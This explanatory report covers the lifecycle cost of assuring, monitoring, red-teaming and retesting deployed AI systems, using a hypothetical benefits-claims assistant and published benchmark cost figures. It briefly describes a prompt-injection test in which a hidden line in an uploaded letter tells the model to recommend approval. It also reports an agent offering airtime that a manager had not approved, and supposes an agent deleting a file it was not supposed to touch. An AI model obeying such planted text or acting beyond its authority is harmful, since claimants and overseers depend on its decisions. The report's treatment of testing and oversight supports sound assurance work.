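# The lifecycle cost of assuring and monitoring deployed AI systems

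## What has to be paid for when an AI system is assured and monitored?

AI assurance is the work of producing evidence on whether an AI system behaves acceptably, both before it enters use and while it is in use. The term comes from accounting. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) explains that an accountant's audit verifies a company's statements, while assurance also examines the processes behind them, and it applies the same distinction to AI. An AI audit usually comes after release and looks for breaches of a standard, whereas assurance continues through the system's whole life, aims at improvement, and may include audits.

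More than one organisation usually pays for assuring and monitoring an AI system. The developer is the company that made the AI model. The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to use, and it may have bought the model from someone else. A system's lifecycle cost is everything it costs from design to retirement, and analysts usually discount later spending so that it counts for less.

### One system from design to retirement

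Suppose a benefits agency wants help with claims. It buys access to a large language model, a program that has learned to write from huge quantities of text. The vendor runs the model on its own computers, and the agency builds an assistant around it. The assistant reads each claim form and the accompanying letters and medical records, summarises the evidence, and drafts a recommendation to approve, refuse or ask for more evidence for a human examiner, who makes the decision.

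This hypothetical agency has a real counterpart in the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which uses a system called Automated Decision Support to assess veterans' benefits claims. The system is one of 13 federal purchases covered in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit arm of the US Congress. GAO divides the life of an AI system into design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring, but says these phases often repeat or run out of order.

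Spending on assurance starts before any model runs, because the agency has to define acceptable behaviour in writing. For instance, the assistant must never invent a medical record and must hand any document it cannot read to an examiner. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) calls such rules production contracts and attaches a measurable threshold to each. Writing these rules takes people who know both benefits law and language models. VA officials told GAO that they lacked the technical expertise to set good criteria for choosing a vendor. Officials on Maven, a military image-analysis programme, could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables because the early contracts lacked clear requirements.

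The next expense is evaluation, which means running the system on chosen tasks and scoring the results. The agency collects past claims whose correct outcome its examiners agree on, and compares the assistant's drafts with them. Software can do much of the scoring. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science describes automated evaluations in which another language model often grades the responses. People still have to choose the cases, write the test code and fix its bugs. The vendor's own tests may be of limited help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2026) noted when it announced a new testing framework that many parts of an evaluation are specific to one application. For example, a general test of reading comprehension will not show whether the agency's assistant applies a disability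 rule correctly.

Red-teaming is an attempt, by people or programs, to make the system fail or cause harm so that someone can fix the faults. A red-teamer might upload a doctor's letter with a hidden line telling the model to recommend approval, or try to get the model to reveal another claimant's records. Red teams look for claims nobody expected, while an evaluation uses claims similar to those the agency expects.

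Some systems are assessed but never enter production. VA bought a tool that searched veterans' survey responses for signs of suicidal thoughts, then retired it in January 2023, before it entered production, because VA concluded that it did not improve enough on existing tools to justify the extra cost. In such cases, the deployer pays for assurance and receives no service, but avoids the extra cost of a tool it does not need.

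Once the assistant is live, monitoring begins: checking its inputs, outputs, actions and accuracy while it is in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, drew on a literature review and three workshops at NIST to sort this work into six kinds. For the claims assistant they would come to something like this:

- functionality: whether the drafts are still correct;
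- operations: whether the service is up and fast enough;
- human factors: whether examiners understand the drafts and give them the right amount of trust;
- security: whether anyone is attacking or misusing the assistant;
- compliance: whether it keeps to privacy and benefits law;
- large-scale impacts: whether, say, one group of claimants fares worse across the whole caseload.

The list matters for a budget because an engineer's dashboard covers little beyond operations. Monitors also raise false alarms, and a person has to check each one to find out that nothing is wrong.

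In human review, people check outputs before or after they take effect. Examiners read the drafts, a supervisor re-examines a sample of finished claims, and an appeals officer re-examines contested ones.

Some errors will eventually get past the checks. Incident response is the work of stopping the harm, finding the cause and putting things right. Suppose the assistant misreads a new date format, and examiners who trust its summaries refuse several hundred claims as late. The agency must then switch off the feature, trace and reopen the affected claims, write to the claimants and repair the fault. When the model belongs to a vendor, it is not obvious who should do this work. Participants in the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for remedying incidents, and Rao and colleagues list the question as open.

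Retraining means training a model further on newer data to restore or improve its accuracy. An agency that rents its model can retrain it only as far as the vendor allows. It can retrain smaller models of its own, such as one that sorts incoming claims by type. Otherwise, it adjusts the written instructions to the model (the prompt) and the reference documents the assistant consults, both of which it controls.

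Every such change calls for revalidation, the repetition of tests after the model, data, prompts or surrounding software have changed. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends testing each update on a permanent set of saved cases and on a fresh set drawn from changed conditions. It also proposes a simple measure of how much an update has altered behaviour:

D = Pr[g₁(x) ≠ g₂(x)]

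Here x is a request, and g₁(x) and g₂(x) are the kinds of outcome the old and new versions give it, such as approve, refuse or pass to an examiner. If 15 of 500 saved claims change outcome, D is 0.03. Some of those 15 changes may be improvements, so the agency can use D only to decide which claims to inspect. D also doesn't count refusal letters that still refuse the claim but now give the wrong reasons, so *RADE* scores the content as well.

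When the agency retires the system, it agrees with the vendor on who keeps which data, tests the replacement on the same saved claims, and preserves its records so that claimants can still appeal old decisions.

### Why one round of testing is not enough

A conventional benefits calculator gives the same answer to the same input until somebody edits its code, so the agency can test it thoroughly once and then retest it after each change. This approach doesn't work for a language model, for several reasons.

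An AI system's outputs vary between runs. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) on 100 everyday office tasks in simulated organisations, running each task three times. The best agent succeeded at least once on 84.0% of the tasks but all three times on only 50.0%. In one task, it played a television programming director whose show had lost its slot. It did everything right on one run, but on the other two it offered an advertiser replacement airtime that the sales manager had not approved. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one of four models had failed, so agents should do better on routine work. Some of the variation also comes from the simulated colleagues, which were themselves language models.

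On a single run, the same agent succeeded 68.2% of the time. If every task had that same chance of success, about 32% of tasks would succeed three times in a row. Half actually did, because the failures cluster on particular tasks. A tester who runs each case only once cannot identify those tasks, so the test budget needs to cover repeated runs. The number of runs needed is unsettled. Chishti and colleagues saw identical prompts pass every check on one run and fail on another, and they leave open how many runs are enough. Computing use and fees also vary between runs of the same task. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this variation as a reliability measure in its own right because it makes budgeting harder.

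A trained model can also become less accurate while the code stays the same, because the data or the world has changed. This is called drift. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) separates data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the right answer to a given input changes. The agency would see data drift if a factory closure led to many claims from people with unfamiliar work histories. A court ruling that widened the definition of disability would cause concept drift, because some claims that were correctly refused before the ruling would now qualify.

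Vendors also update hosted models without changing the version name or the address to which customers' software connects. Chishti and colleagues cite a measurement by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in which the share of GPT-4's generated code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. They also cite Anthropic's account of three faults in August 2025, one of which misrouted up to 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. Their own trial, with 25 prompts and several Claude models, is weaker evidence. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next. They read this as a sign of a silent update, but ordinary variation between runs could produce the same result.

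Such changes are easy to miss. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing guide for businesses, gives the example of a travel assistant that is instructed to list non-stop flights first but occasionally stops doing so after a quiet update. The change triggers no error message, so tools that monitor only errors and delays would miss it, and weeks pass before falling satisfaction scores reveal the pattern. The guide recommends running regression tests (repeats of old tests that the system used to pass) continuously, which makes testing an ongoing cost, whereas conventional software incurs it at release.

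### Prevention, checking and failure

Manufacturers have long sorted costs like these into four categories. *Quality and Operational Excellence* (Basu, 2023) traces the analysis of quality costs to Joseph Juran in 1951 and the four categories to Armand Feigenbaum in 1956. *Cost of Quality (COQ)*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, defines them. Prevention costs cover avoiding defects through clear specifications, planning and training. Appraisal costs, or checking costs, cover measuring whether the product meets its specification. Internal failure costs arise from defects that the organisation finds before the customer receives the product, and external failure costs arise from defects found afterwards.

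*A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006) adapts the scheme to software with two refinements that suit AI well. It splits the cost of checking into set-up costs, such as tools and a test environment, and execution costs, which are mostly staff time. It splits the cost of failure into the cost of removing the fault and the cost of its effects, such as compensation. In the date-format incident, repairing the software is a removal cost, while reopening claims and making late payments are effect costs. The size of one does not determine the size of the other.

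Most assurance tasks are easy to classify. Evaluation, monitoring and revalidation are checking, or appraisal. So is red-teaming, by analogy with *Cybersecurity Cost of Quality* (2017), which classes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a computer system) as appraisal. Human review is harder to classify. The time an examiner spends reading a draft is checking, but time spent rewriting a bad one is internal failure, because the claimant has not yet seen it. An agency that logs only total review time cannot tell how much of it goes to checking and how much to correcting the assistant's poor work. Retraining is prevention when the agency schedules it to keep ahead of drift, and a failure cost when it repairs a decline that has already done damage.

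### How often, how much and who pays

Whoever draws up the budget needs to know more about whether each of these tasks is a one-off or recurring cost, and whether that cost is fixed or rises with the number of claims. The table groups the claims assistant's costs in both ways.

| Task | Quality-cost class | One-off or recurring | What makes it grow | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing requirements, training staff | Prevention | Mostly one-off | Largely fixed | Deployer |
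| Evaluation before release | Checking | One-off | Fixed; depends on number of cases and repeat runs | Developer for general tests, deployer for its own |
| Red-teaming | Checking | Once before release, again after major changes | Fixed per exercise | Developer, deployer or outside evaluator |
| Monitoring | Checking | Recurring | Fixed set-up, then number of claims | Deployer |
| Human review | Checking; internal failure for corrections | Recurring | Number of claims | Deployer |
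| Incident response | Mostly external failure | Irregular | Number of people affected | Deployer and public |
| Retraining | Prevention or failure | Recurring | Pace of drift | Whoever controls the model |
| Revalidation | Checking | Recurring | Number of changes | Deployer |

The cost of revalidation depends on the number of changes to the system, many of which the vendor decides, so it is hard to class as either fixed or rising with caseload. An agency with a small, steady caseload may still have to do a lot of retesting in a given year. The cost of human review grows with every claim unless the agency reviews only a sample, which saves money but increases the risk of failure.

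Some costs shift in ways the last column does not show. A developer recovers its testing costs through the price of the model but does not take on the deployer's testing. Chishti and colleagues point out that providers publish no specification of behaviour for customers to test against, so the customer has to write one. The deployer or developer may pay a fee to an outside evaluator, one independent of the teams that build and run the system. Otherwise, the evaluator has to cover the cost of its work itself or find a grant. Kim and colleagues favour outside evaluators because they have fewer conflicts of interest.

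The public bears part of the cost when an AI system fails. A claimant who is wrongly refused may spend days appealing or go months without income. No agency's accounts record these losses, so loose checking can look cheap to the deployer.

### Assurance and ordinary maintenance

The agency also pays running and maintenance costs that are not part of assurance. Quality Magazine defines the cost of quality as any cost that the organisation would not have incurred if quality were perfect. Test sets, red teams, accuracy monitors and the reopening of claims fit this definition, because the agency would not pay for them if the assistant never erred and everyone knew it. It would still pay for the vendor's usage fees, the help desk and the engineers who connect the assistant to a new records database, so these are running and maintenance costs.

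Retraining counts as a quality cost when it is done because accuracy has slipped. If the purpose is to let the assistant handle a new type of benefit, retraining is an extension of the product, and only the revalidation that follows counts as assurance. Wagner left maintenance out of his model but acknowledged that it could be included.

Budgets tend not to separate the cost of running an AI system from the cost of assuring it, partly because the same engineers and logs serve both purposes. An engineer may investigate a slow response in the morning and a wrong one in the afternoon, and book both to support. Shortcuts in the original engineering also make the costs harder to separate, because they create later work, known as technical debt, that is part repair and part retesting. GAO found that agencies often buy AI as a service, with the vendor supplying capabilities continuously, and a single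 service fee may not show how much of it pays for testing. Buyers may also leave out both kinds of cost. Officials on Project Linchpin, the US Army's programme for AI infrastructure, told GAO that government buyers often count only the cost of training a model and overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterwards.

Labour is the hardest cost to separate. Rao and colleagues list the tracking of indirect costs, including human labour, as a gap in current monitoring practice. The claims department pays the agency's examiners, who were deciding claims long before the assistant was introduced, so their full salaries should not be counted as the cost of human review. The assurance cost is the extra time they spend checking and correcting drafts, which the agency can calculate only if it recorded how long claims took before the assistant was in use.

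## How is a lifecycle cost estimate built, and which percentages can be trusted?

To turn its list of assurance tasks into a budget figure, the claims agency has to add up costs that fall in different years. GAO's *Cost Estimating and Assessment Guide* (2020) sets out the standard method US government estimators use for this. The method applies to purchases of every kind, from ships to computer systems, and it works for AI as long as the estimator can find the data.

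### From a list of tasks to a total

GAO's *Cost Estimating Best Practices and the Estimating Process* divides the work into 12 steps. The estimator first defines the purpose of the estimate and describes the system. For the claims assistant, the description would give the number of claims a year, the model, and the share of drafts that a supervisor re-examines. The estimator then draws up a work breakdown structure, which lists everything the system needs in enough detail that no cost is left out or counted twice. The estimate has to cover the whole life of the system.

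It is easy to count the same AI cost twice. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) splits the yearly cost of an AI agent into labour for maintenance and review, computing for training, fixed operating costs, serving costs (the number of requests times the cost of each) and any failure costs not already counted. It warns against adding estimated processor rental to a vendor's fee that already covers it, and against counting rework hours under both labour and failure. The claims agency would make the second mistake if it counted the time an examiner spends rewriting a bad draft under both human review and errors.

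The estimator then writes down the ground rules, including the time horizon. Five years is a common choice for software, because the US Bureau of Economic Analysis assigns that service life to custom software. An agency that rents its model may need to budget for replacing it at least once in that period, because the vendor decides when to withdraw it.

The agency then prices each item. GAO wants prices to come from records of comparable programmes, adjusted for inflation. Measured prices exist for some evaluations, but much of the rest is staff time, which the agency can price as hours multiplied by hourly pay. If a supervisor re-examines 2% of 100,000 claims a year and spends 15 minutes on each, the work takes 500 hours a year.

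Discounting brings the years together:

L = C₀ + Σ Cₜ / (1 + d)ᵗ, summed over the years t = 1 to T

L is the lifecycle cost, C₀ the upfront cost, Cₜ the cost in year t, T the number of years and d the discount rate. A later payment counts for less because the money can earn a return in the meantime. At a rate of 5%, $100 due in one year counts as $95.24 today, and $100 due in five years counts as $78.35. The rate has to match the prices, so if the estimate includes future pay rises, d should include inflation too.

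The formula produces a single number that will almost certainly be wrong, so two further steps examine how wrong it might be. Sensitivity testing changes one assumption at a time to find out which ones matter. Risk analysis varies the assumptions together and attaches a level of confidence to the total. Huwyler (2025), in *The Risk-Adjusted Intelligence Dividend*, recommends doing this by Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws a value for every uncertain item, adds them up, and repeats the process thousands of times. Management then sees the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the simulated totals. Nine out of ten simulated totals fall below the 90th percentile. The results depend on the ranges the estimator enters, and Huwyler concedes that there is no historical data for setting those ranges for novel AI threats.

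A project team that wants approval has a reason to keep its estimate low. GAO's *Types of Cost Estimates* therefore describes an independent estimate, which a separate team prepares and then reconciles with the first. The last step is to replace estimates with actual costs as they come in. After a year, the agency will know how many updates the vendor made and how many hours its own staff spent retesting, and it can correct its estimates for the remaining years.

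### IBM's forecasting system

Complete cost records for real AI systems are hard to find. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, reuse one from a 2021 MIT research brief by Thompson, Borge and colleagues. A deep-learning forecasting system built by IBM cost $1,765,000 upfront and $242,840 a year to maintain. Most of the money went to IBM's engineers, the client's engineers and subject-matter experts. These figures are in roughly 2018 prices, since Li and colleagues adjust them for wage growth from early 2018.

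At a 5% discount rate, the first year of maintenance has a present value of about $231,000 and the fifth about $190,000. All five years total about $1.05 million. Adding the upfront cost gives a lifecycle cost of $2.82 million, of which maintenance makes up 37%. In 2024 dollars, Li and colleagues put the upfront cost at about $2.14 million and annual maintenance at about $295,000, which leaves maintenance's share unchanged.

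The result depends on some assumptions much more than others:

| Assumption changed | Lifecycle cost | Maintenance share |
|---|---|---|
| None (5 years, 5%) | $2.82 million | 37% |
| 3 years of use | $2.43 million | 27% |
| 10 years of use | $3.64 million | 52% |
| Discount rate of 10% | $2.69 million | 34% |
| Maintenance costs 50% more | $3.34 million | 47% |

Doubling the discount rate changes the share by only three percentage points, so it matters little that Li and colleagues support their 5% rate with a Forbes Advisor article on average stock-market returns. The length of use matters far more. If an organisation expects to replace its system after three years but keeps it for ten, maintenance will cost more than building the system did, even if the annual bill never rises.

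This case is a weak guide to the cost of assuring a language model. It is old, and a forecast is easy to check against the real figure later, whereas someone has to read a drafted benefits decision to judge it. Maintenance also covers more than assurance. Li and colleagues include monitoring, new data, retraining, handling drift, and long-term reliability and safety, and the case gives no breakdown. Any testing before release is part of the $1,765,000. Assurance's true share of the lifecycle cost could therefore be higher or lower than 37%.

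A flat annual figure also fails to show that some prices rise while others fall. Li and colleagues assume that the price of computing falls by a factor of 1.22 every year, while the wage index they use rose about 21.5% between early 2018 and late 2024, or nearly 3% a year. If IBM's maintenance bill grew at that rate, its present value would be $1.14 million instead of $1.05 million. By contrast, a retraining run that costs $100 today would cost $37 in year five, with a present value of $29.

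The cost also depends on how often the work is repeated. For computer-vision systems, Li and colleagues assume 1,000 training rounds during development and six a year afterwards, each with a complete new set of labelled images. By their formulas, the retraining rounds account for only about 1.5% of the owner's spending on training computation over five years, but the new images account for about 96% of the spending on data, because people have to label every set. These shares depend on the assumption of six full renewals a year, which many owners would find excessive, but they show why an estimate that counts only the computing cost of retraining can miss most of the expense.

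### A modelled budget for AI agents

The IBM case does not involve a language model. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) includes a recent budget that does. It models AI agents that handle faults and alerts in a large organisation's computer systems. Goujon, a senior engineer at IBM in France, imagines an organisation with 500 software components that produce 36,500 events a year, from false alarms to major incidents.

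The agents cost €450,222 a year to run, in three parts:

- Inference, meaning the use of the trained model, costs €30,222, or 7%. The agents process 1.68 billion tokens (the fragments of text by which vendors charge) at €18 per million.
- Human roles cost €270,000, or 60%. Two full-time employees write, audit and revise the rules that limit what the agents may do.
- The governance platform costs €150,000, or 33%. It covers the software that enforces the rules, logging, monitoring and simulated attacks.

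Goujon labels every parameter a design target and states that no value in the book comes from a pilot. The 60% share, for example, follows from his choice of two employees and would fall to 43% with one.

The budget also leaves out two large items, construction and the supervision of the agents' actions. Goujon does not price construction because he says it varies too much between organisations. He deducts the supervision, €337,808 a year, from savings instead of including it in the €450,222 budget. By the definitions used for the claims assistant, that supervision is human review and belongs in the assurance bill. If it is added to the budget, people account for 77% of the new total and inference for less than 4%.

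Goujon's treatment of uncertainty is more useful than his central figure. He runs an optimistic scenario, with a yearly cost of €315,333, and a conservative one, with a yearly cost of €800,594. He also moves one group of assumptions at a time to its conservative value and recalculates the ratio of net savings to running cost, which is 2.78 in the central case. Higher inference costs reduce it to 2.42, more staff to 2.14, a more expensive platform to 2.08, and more supervision and errors to 1.54. An owner with limited time for estimating should therefore spend much more of it on how much checking the agents will need than on the price of tokens. However, Goujon gives no probabilities for the scenarios, so readers can't tell how likely a bill of €800,000 is.

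### The choice of denominator

A percentage can make the same assurance bill look enormous or trivial. Take Goujon's human roles and governance platform together, which come to €420,000 a year, and suppose for illustration that building the system cost €2 million:

| Compared with | Amount | Governance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| A year of inference | €30,222 | 1,390% |
| Construction (assumed) | €2 million | 21% |
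| A year's running cost | €450,222 | 93% |
| Lifecycle cost over five years at 5% | €3.95 million | 46% |
| A year of handling the same events without agents | €4.98 million | 8% |

The lifecycle row compares five years of governance costs, discounted to €1.82 million, with five years of total costs. The other rows use one year of governance costs.

A share can also change while the amount of checking stays the same. If the vendor halved its token price, the ratio of governance cost to inference cost would rise from about 14 to about 28. Companies also commonly track the cost of serving and maintaining their models per customer, per dollar earned or as a percentage of annual recurring revenue, according to *Scaling ML Products At Startups* (2023), a practitioner's guide. A fast-growing company can report a falling percentage of revenue without saving anything. Under the guide's approach,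 companies can also divide the cost of operations staff between improving models and keeping existing ones working, so the numerator depends on an accounting choice too.

The choice of comparison should depend on the decision. An engineer deciding how many outputs to have a second model grade can compare the grading fees with the cost of inference. A finance department needs the lifecycle cost. Someone deciding whether to use AI at all should compare its total cost, including assurance, with the cost of doing the work without AI.

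### Where the rules of thumb come from

Several percentages circulate as guides for organisations that have no records of their own. None of those below comes with published data.

Huwyler writes that "research suggests" model maintenance costs 15–25% of the initial development cost every year, citing a 2023 report by the consultancy Gartner. The report's title, *How to Build a Successful Data Quality Strategy*, refers to data quality rather than model maintenance. Huwyler gives no sample, survey or calculation, so a reader cannot tell which systems the range describes or what counts as maintenance.

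Annual maintenance of IBM's forecasting system came to 13.8% of the upfront cost, just below the range of 15% to 25%. The rule is therefore plausible for a system that an organisation builds itself, though one case cannot confirm it. Over five years at a 5% discount rate, that range would make maintenance 39% to 52% of the lifecycle cost. The rule suits the claims agency badly, because an agency that rents a model may spend little on development and a great deal on human review. A budget set as a percentage of development cost would then be too small.

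Another rule puts evaluation at 10–15% of spending on models. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, write that evaluation suites "can easily consume" this share of an organisation's production budget for language models. They cite a guide by Digital Applied, an agency that sells evaluation services. The guide appears to be *Building an AI Agent Evaluation Pipeline* (2026), which matches several other figures they take from it. In that article, however, the agency recommends 10–15% as a ceiling, and only for automated judges, the language models that grade another model's output. It advises acting if their cost approaches 25%, and gives no data for either number.

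A suggested limit on one item thus became a description of what evaluation typically costs. The difference is large in practice because the limit excludes staff costs. The same article recommends that experts label at least 100 examples before anyone trusts an automated judge, and that the judge be recalibrated every month. In Goujon's model, 10–15% of inference would be roughly €3,000 to €4,500 a year, less than two weeks' pay for one of his employees.

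Digital Applied also reports, citing unnamed practitioners, that evaluation takes 60–80% of development time in successful teams. The two claims are compatible because the first concerns computing fees during use and the second concerns staff time before release. But someone who saw only one of them would conclude that evaluation is either a minor expense or most of the work. If 60–80% of the upfront cost of IBM's system had gone to evaluation, that would have been $1.1 million to $1.4 million.

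Huwyler also recommends reserving 10–15% of the AI operating budget for emerging threats, sudden losses of performance and whatever else the estimate missed. This reserve is separate from the ceiling on automated judges, which has the same range. He calls the figure best practice without citing a source, and later describes it as a starting point until each organisation has calibrated its own. A risk analysis offers a better basis. If the median estimate of an agency's yearly cost is $500,000 and the 90th percentile is $650,000, a reserve of $150,000 added to the median would cover nine outcomes in ten. That reserve is 30% of the median, twice the top of Huwyler's range, though a system with steadier costs would need less.

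## What does it cost to test a system before release and after each change?

Testing has better price data than most other assurance work because several research groups have published what they paid to test AI agents. Nearly all of these figures come from benchmarks, which are public sets of tasks for comparing models. A deployer such as the claims agency mostly needs its own tests. These can cost far less to run than benchmarks and more to write, but the same factors determine the cost of both kinds of test.

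### What drives the bill

A tester pays for every attempt at every task. The price of an attempt depends on how many steps the agent takes, how much text it reads and writes at each step, and what the vendor charges per token. It also depends on the scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and controls when it tries again. Long attempts are especially expensive because the agent usually rereads its earlier work at each step, so it has more text to process each time.

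The cost of testing for a year is:

T = R × k × C + G + W

R is the number of releases, counting the first and every later change that requires a full retest. k is the number of times the tester runs the whole test set at each release. C is the cost of one full run, which is the number of tasks times the average cost of an attempt. G is the cost of grading. W is the labour of writing test cases, renewing them and studying the results.

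Grading costs almost nothing when ordinary code can check the answer, for example whether a draft names the right benefit. *AI Assurance* therefore recommends code checks wherever possible, and automated judges only for text that calls for judgement. The choice of judge can greatly affect the cost. In PaperBench, a benchmark that asks an agent to reproduce 20 machine-learning papers, running one agent costs about $8,000 in vendor fees, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Grading the results with OpenAI's small o3-mini model adds $1,320. Using the larger o1 model instead would cost about $16,600, twice the cost of the run. A judge that scores every output must also be paid for at every repeat and every release, so G grows with k and R.

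### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

The most detailed public accounts come from a project led by researchers at Princeton University. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service. They wrote common software to run all the tests on hundreds of rented machines at once, which cut the time from weeks to hours. They recorded the cost of every attempt, and the 21,730 attempts came to about $40,000 at September 2025 prices, an average of $1.84 each.

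That figure covers computing but not the engineers' time. Setting up a single benchmark could take a person-week before the common software existed. The researchers also had to discard one set of results after paying for the runs, because a scaffold for the customer-service benchmark turned out to contain some of the test examples. They never ran Claude Opus 4.1, one of the most expensive models, on Online Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 website tasks, because they expected it to cost about $20,000.

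Spending more did not reliably improve results. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with one scaffold completed 42% of the tasks for $171, while Claude Sonnet 4 with another completed 40% for $1,577. On eight of the nine benchmarks, a cheaper option did at least as well as the most expensive one. Kapoor and colleagues also compared the same models at lower and higher reasoning settings, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

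Higher token use tended to go with higher accuracy on six of the nine benchmarks. The link between dollars and accuracy is weaker because token prices vary so much. Claude Opus 4.1 cost 150 times as much per input token as Gemini 2.0 Flash. A deployer's choice of model and scaffold therefore largely determines the cost of testing for as long as the system runs. The agency cannot save money by testing a cheaper model than the one it uses, so it should work out the cost of testing before it chooses a model and scaffold.

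### Why repeats multiply the cost

Kapoor and colleagues ran each combination of model, scaffold and benchmark once. Hugging Face estimates that running each one eight times would have raised the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000, because every repeat costs as much as the first run.

One reason for choosing eight runs is a result on τ-bench, the family of customer-service tests that supplied the leaderboard's airline benchmark. An agent's success rate there could fall from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on all eight. But the right number of runs depends on how rare a fault the tester needs to find. If a fault appears in 10% of runs, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing it at least once in k runs is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 10% for one run, 57% for eight and 90% for 22.

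A tester can save money by repeating only some cases. To compare an old model with a possible replacement, *AI Assurance* suggests running the failing cases several more times on both. If 20% of cases fail the first time and the agency repeats only those, seven times each, it pays for the equivalent of 2.4 full runs instead of eight. The drawback is that a case that fails 10% of the time will usually pass its first run, so most such cases would never be repeated. The agency would do better to also repeat the cases where an error would do the most harm, even if they passed.

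Repeated testing has already changed how the Princeton University group spends its money. *HAL*, the group's leaderboard website, reports 26,597 attempts and notes that the team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

### What one run costs

Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected the cost of 242 runs from the leaderboard, about $46,000 in total. A run here means one agent attempting every task in a benchmark once. The prices are mostly from 2025:

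| Benchmark | Type of task | Tasks | Median cost per run | Highest cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online Mind2Web | Using live websites | 300 | $276 | $1,610 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | Fixing software faults | 50 | $163 | $1,600 |
| GAIA | Questions that need web search | 165 | $140 | $2,829 |
| SciCode | Scientific programming | 65 | $67 | $625 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Reproducing published research | 45 | $66 | $510 |
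| USACO | Programming contests | 307 | $56 | $276 |
| TAU-bench Airline | Airline customer service | 50 | $22 | $180 |

The seven medians add up to $790, or roughly $800. A company that runs all seven benchmarks eight times for each of 12 releases a year would therefore pay about $800 × 8 × 12 = $76,800 a year before grading and labour. With one run per release, it would pay about $9,600. With eight runs and the highest cost on every benchmark, it would pay about $732,000. The tests are the same in all three cases, so a company cannot estimate the cost well from a list of planned tests alone.

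More recent prices vary just as much. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the cost in June 2026 of running three leading models with the same scaffold. One run of GAIA cost $122 with GPT-5.5 and $1,305 with Claude 5. The most expensive run listed, on 517 software faults that involve images, cost $2,270.

### How to make tests cheaper

The earliest savings came from static tests, in which a model answers each question once and takes no further steps. Researchers found that they could cut the computing for HELM, a large collection of such tests, by a factor of 100 to 200 and still rank the models in nearly the same order. Others cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%. Both results appear in Hugging Face's article. Such large cuts are possible because thousands of questions separate strong models from weak ones in much the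 same way, so most are redundant.

Ndzomga looked for similar savings in agent tests by keeping only the tasks that 30–70% of earlier agents passed. The information a task gives about an agent's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of agents that pass it. This product is highest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to about 0.05 at p = 0.95, where almost every agent passes and the task can hardly separate good agents from bad ones.

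The filter removed 44–70% of the tasks, depending on the benchmark, which cuts the cost of a run by a factor of about 1.8 to 3.3. Hugging Face rounds this to 2–3.5. Agent tests shrink less than static ones because they start with dozens or hundreds of tasks instead of thousands, and each remaining task still needs a full attempt with many steps. Results also depend on the scaffold, so a small set of tasks that works for one scaffold may give misleading results with another.

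The filter needs pass rates from five to ten full runs before it works. On the six benchmarks with both usable filters and price data, it cuts the median cost of testing an agent from $723 to about $276. If a company first had to pay $7,230 for ten full runs, it would recover the money after 17 reduced runs, or about two months at the 96 runs a year in the example above.

A deployer should be careful with this method, though, because Ndzomga designed it to rank agents. In his hardest test of ranking, the best ways of choosing tasks still put 90% of pairs of agents in the right order. Predictions of the agents' actual scores were much less dependable, explaining 90% of the variation in the easiest test but only 54% in the hardest. The claims agency wants to know whether its assistant is good enough to use, which depends on the assistant's score rather than its rank.

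The filter also discards tasks that almost every agent passes, and most of a deployer's regression tests are of that kind. This could remove safety tests. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), at least 95% of the tested systems passed 28 of the tasks, and 26 of those tested whether agents resist unsafe pressure or report misconduct. The paper calls the 28 tasks candidates for replacement because they do little to show which model is better. That is reasonable for a ranking, but an agency could still use the tasks to detect whether an update had caused its assistant to start failing them.

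Another way to cut testing costs is to stop an attempt once its result is clear. Shi and colleagues describe an agent that took 45 steps to fix a software fault but made the decisive one-line change at step 23. They trained two small prediction programs on more than 21,000 recorded attempts by other agents. At each step, one program estimates the chance of success and the other the chance of failure. If either estimate passes a threshold, the test stops and records the predicted result.

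On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults, about 35% of attempts ended early with a threshold of 95%, and the predictions that ended them were right 95% of the time. This saved 33% of input tokens and 29% of output tokens, and changed an agent's measured success rate by an average of 1.1 percentage points. A threshold of 75% saved 82% of input tokens but changed the success rate by an average of 4.1 points. On the other two benchmarks, the program that predicts success was much less useful, so most of the savings came from predicting failures.

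A tester can combine the two approaches, since one reduces the number of tasks and the other reduces the cost of each. If a filter removed half the tasks and early stopping saved 30% of the cost of the rest, a run would cost 35% of the full price. But early stopping suits tests of ability better than tests of safety. An agent could finish its task correctly and then delete a file it wasn't supposed to touch, and a test that had already stopped would miss the deletion.

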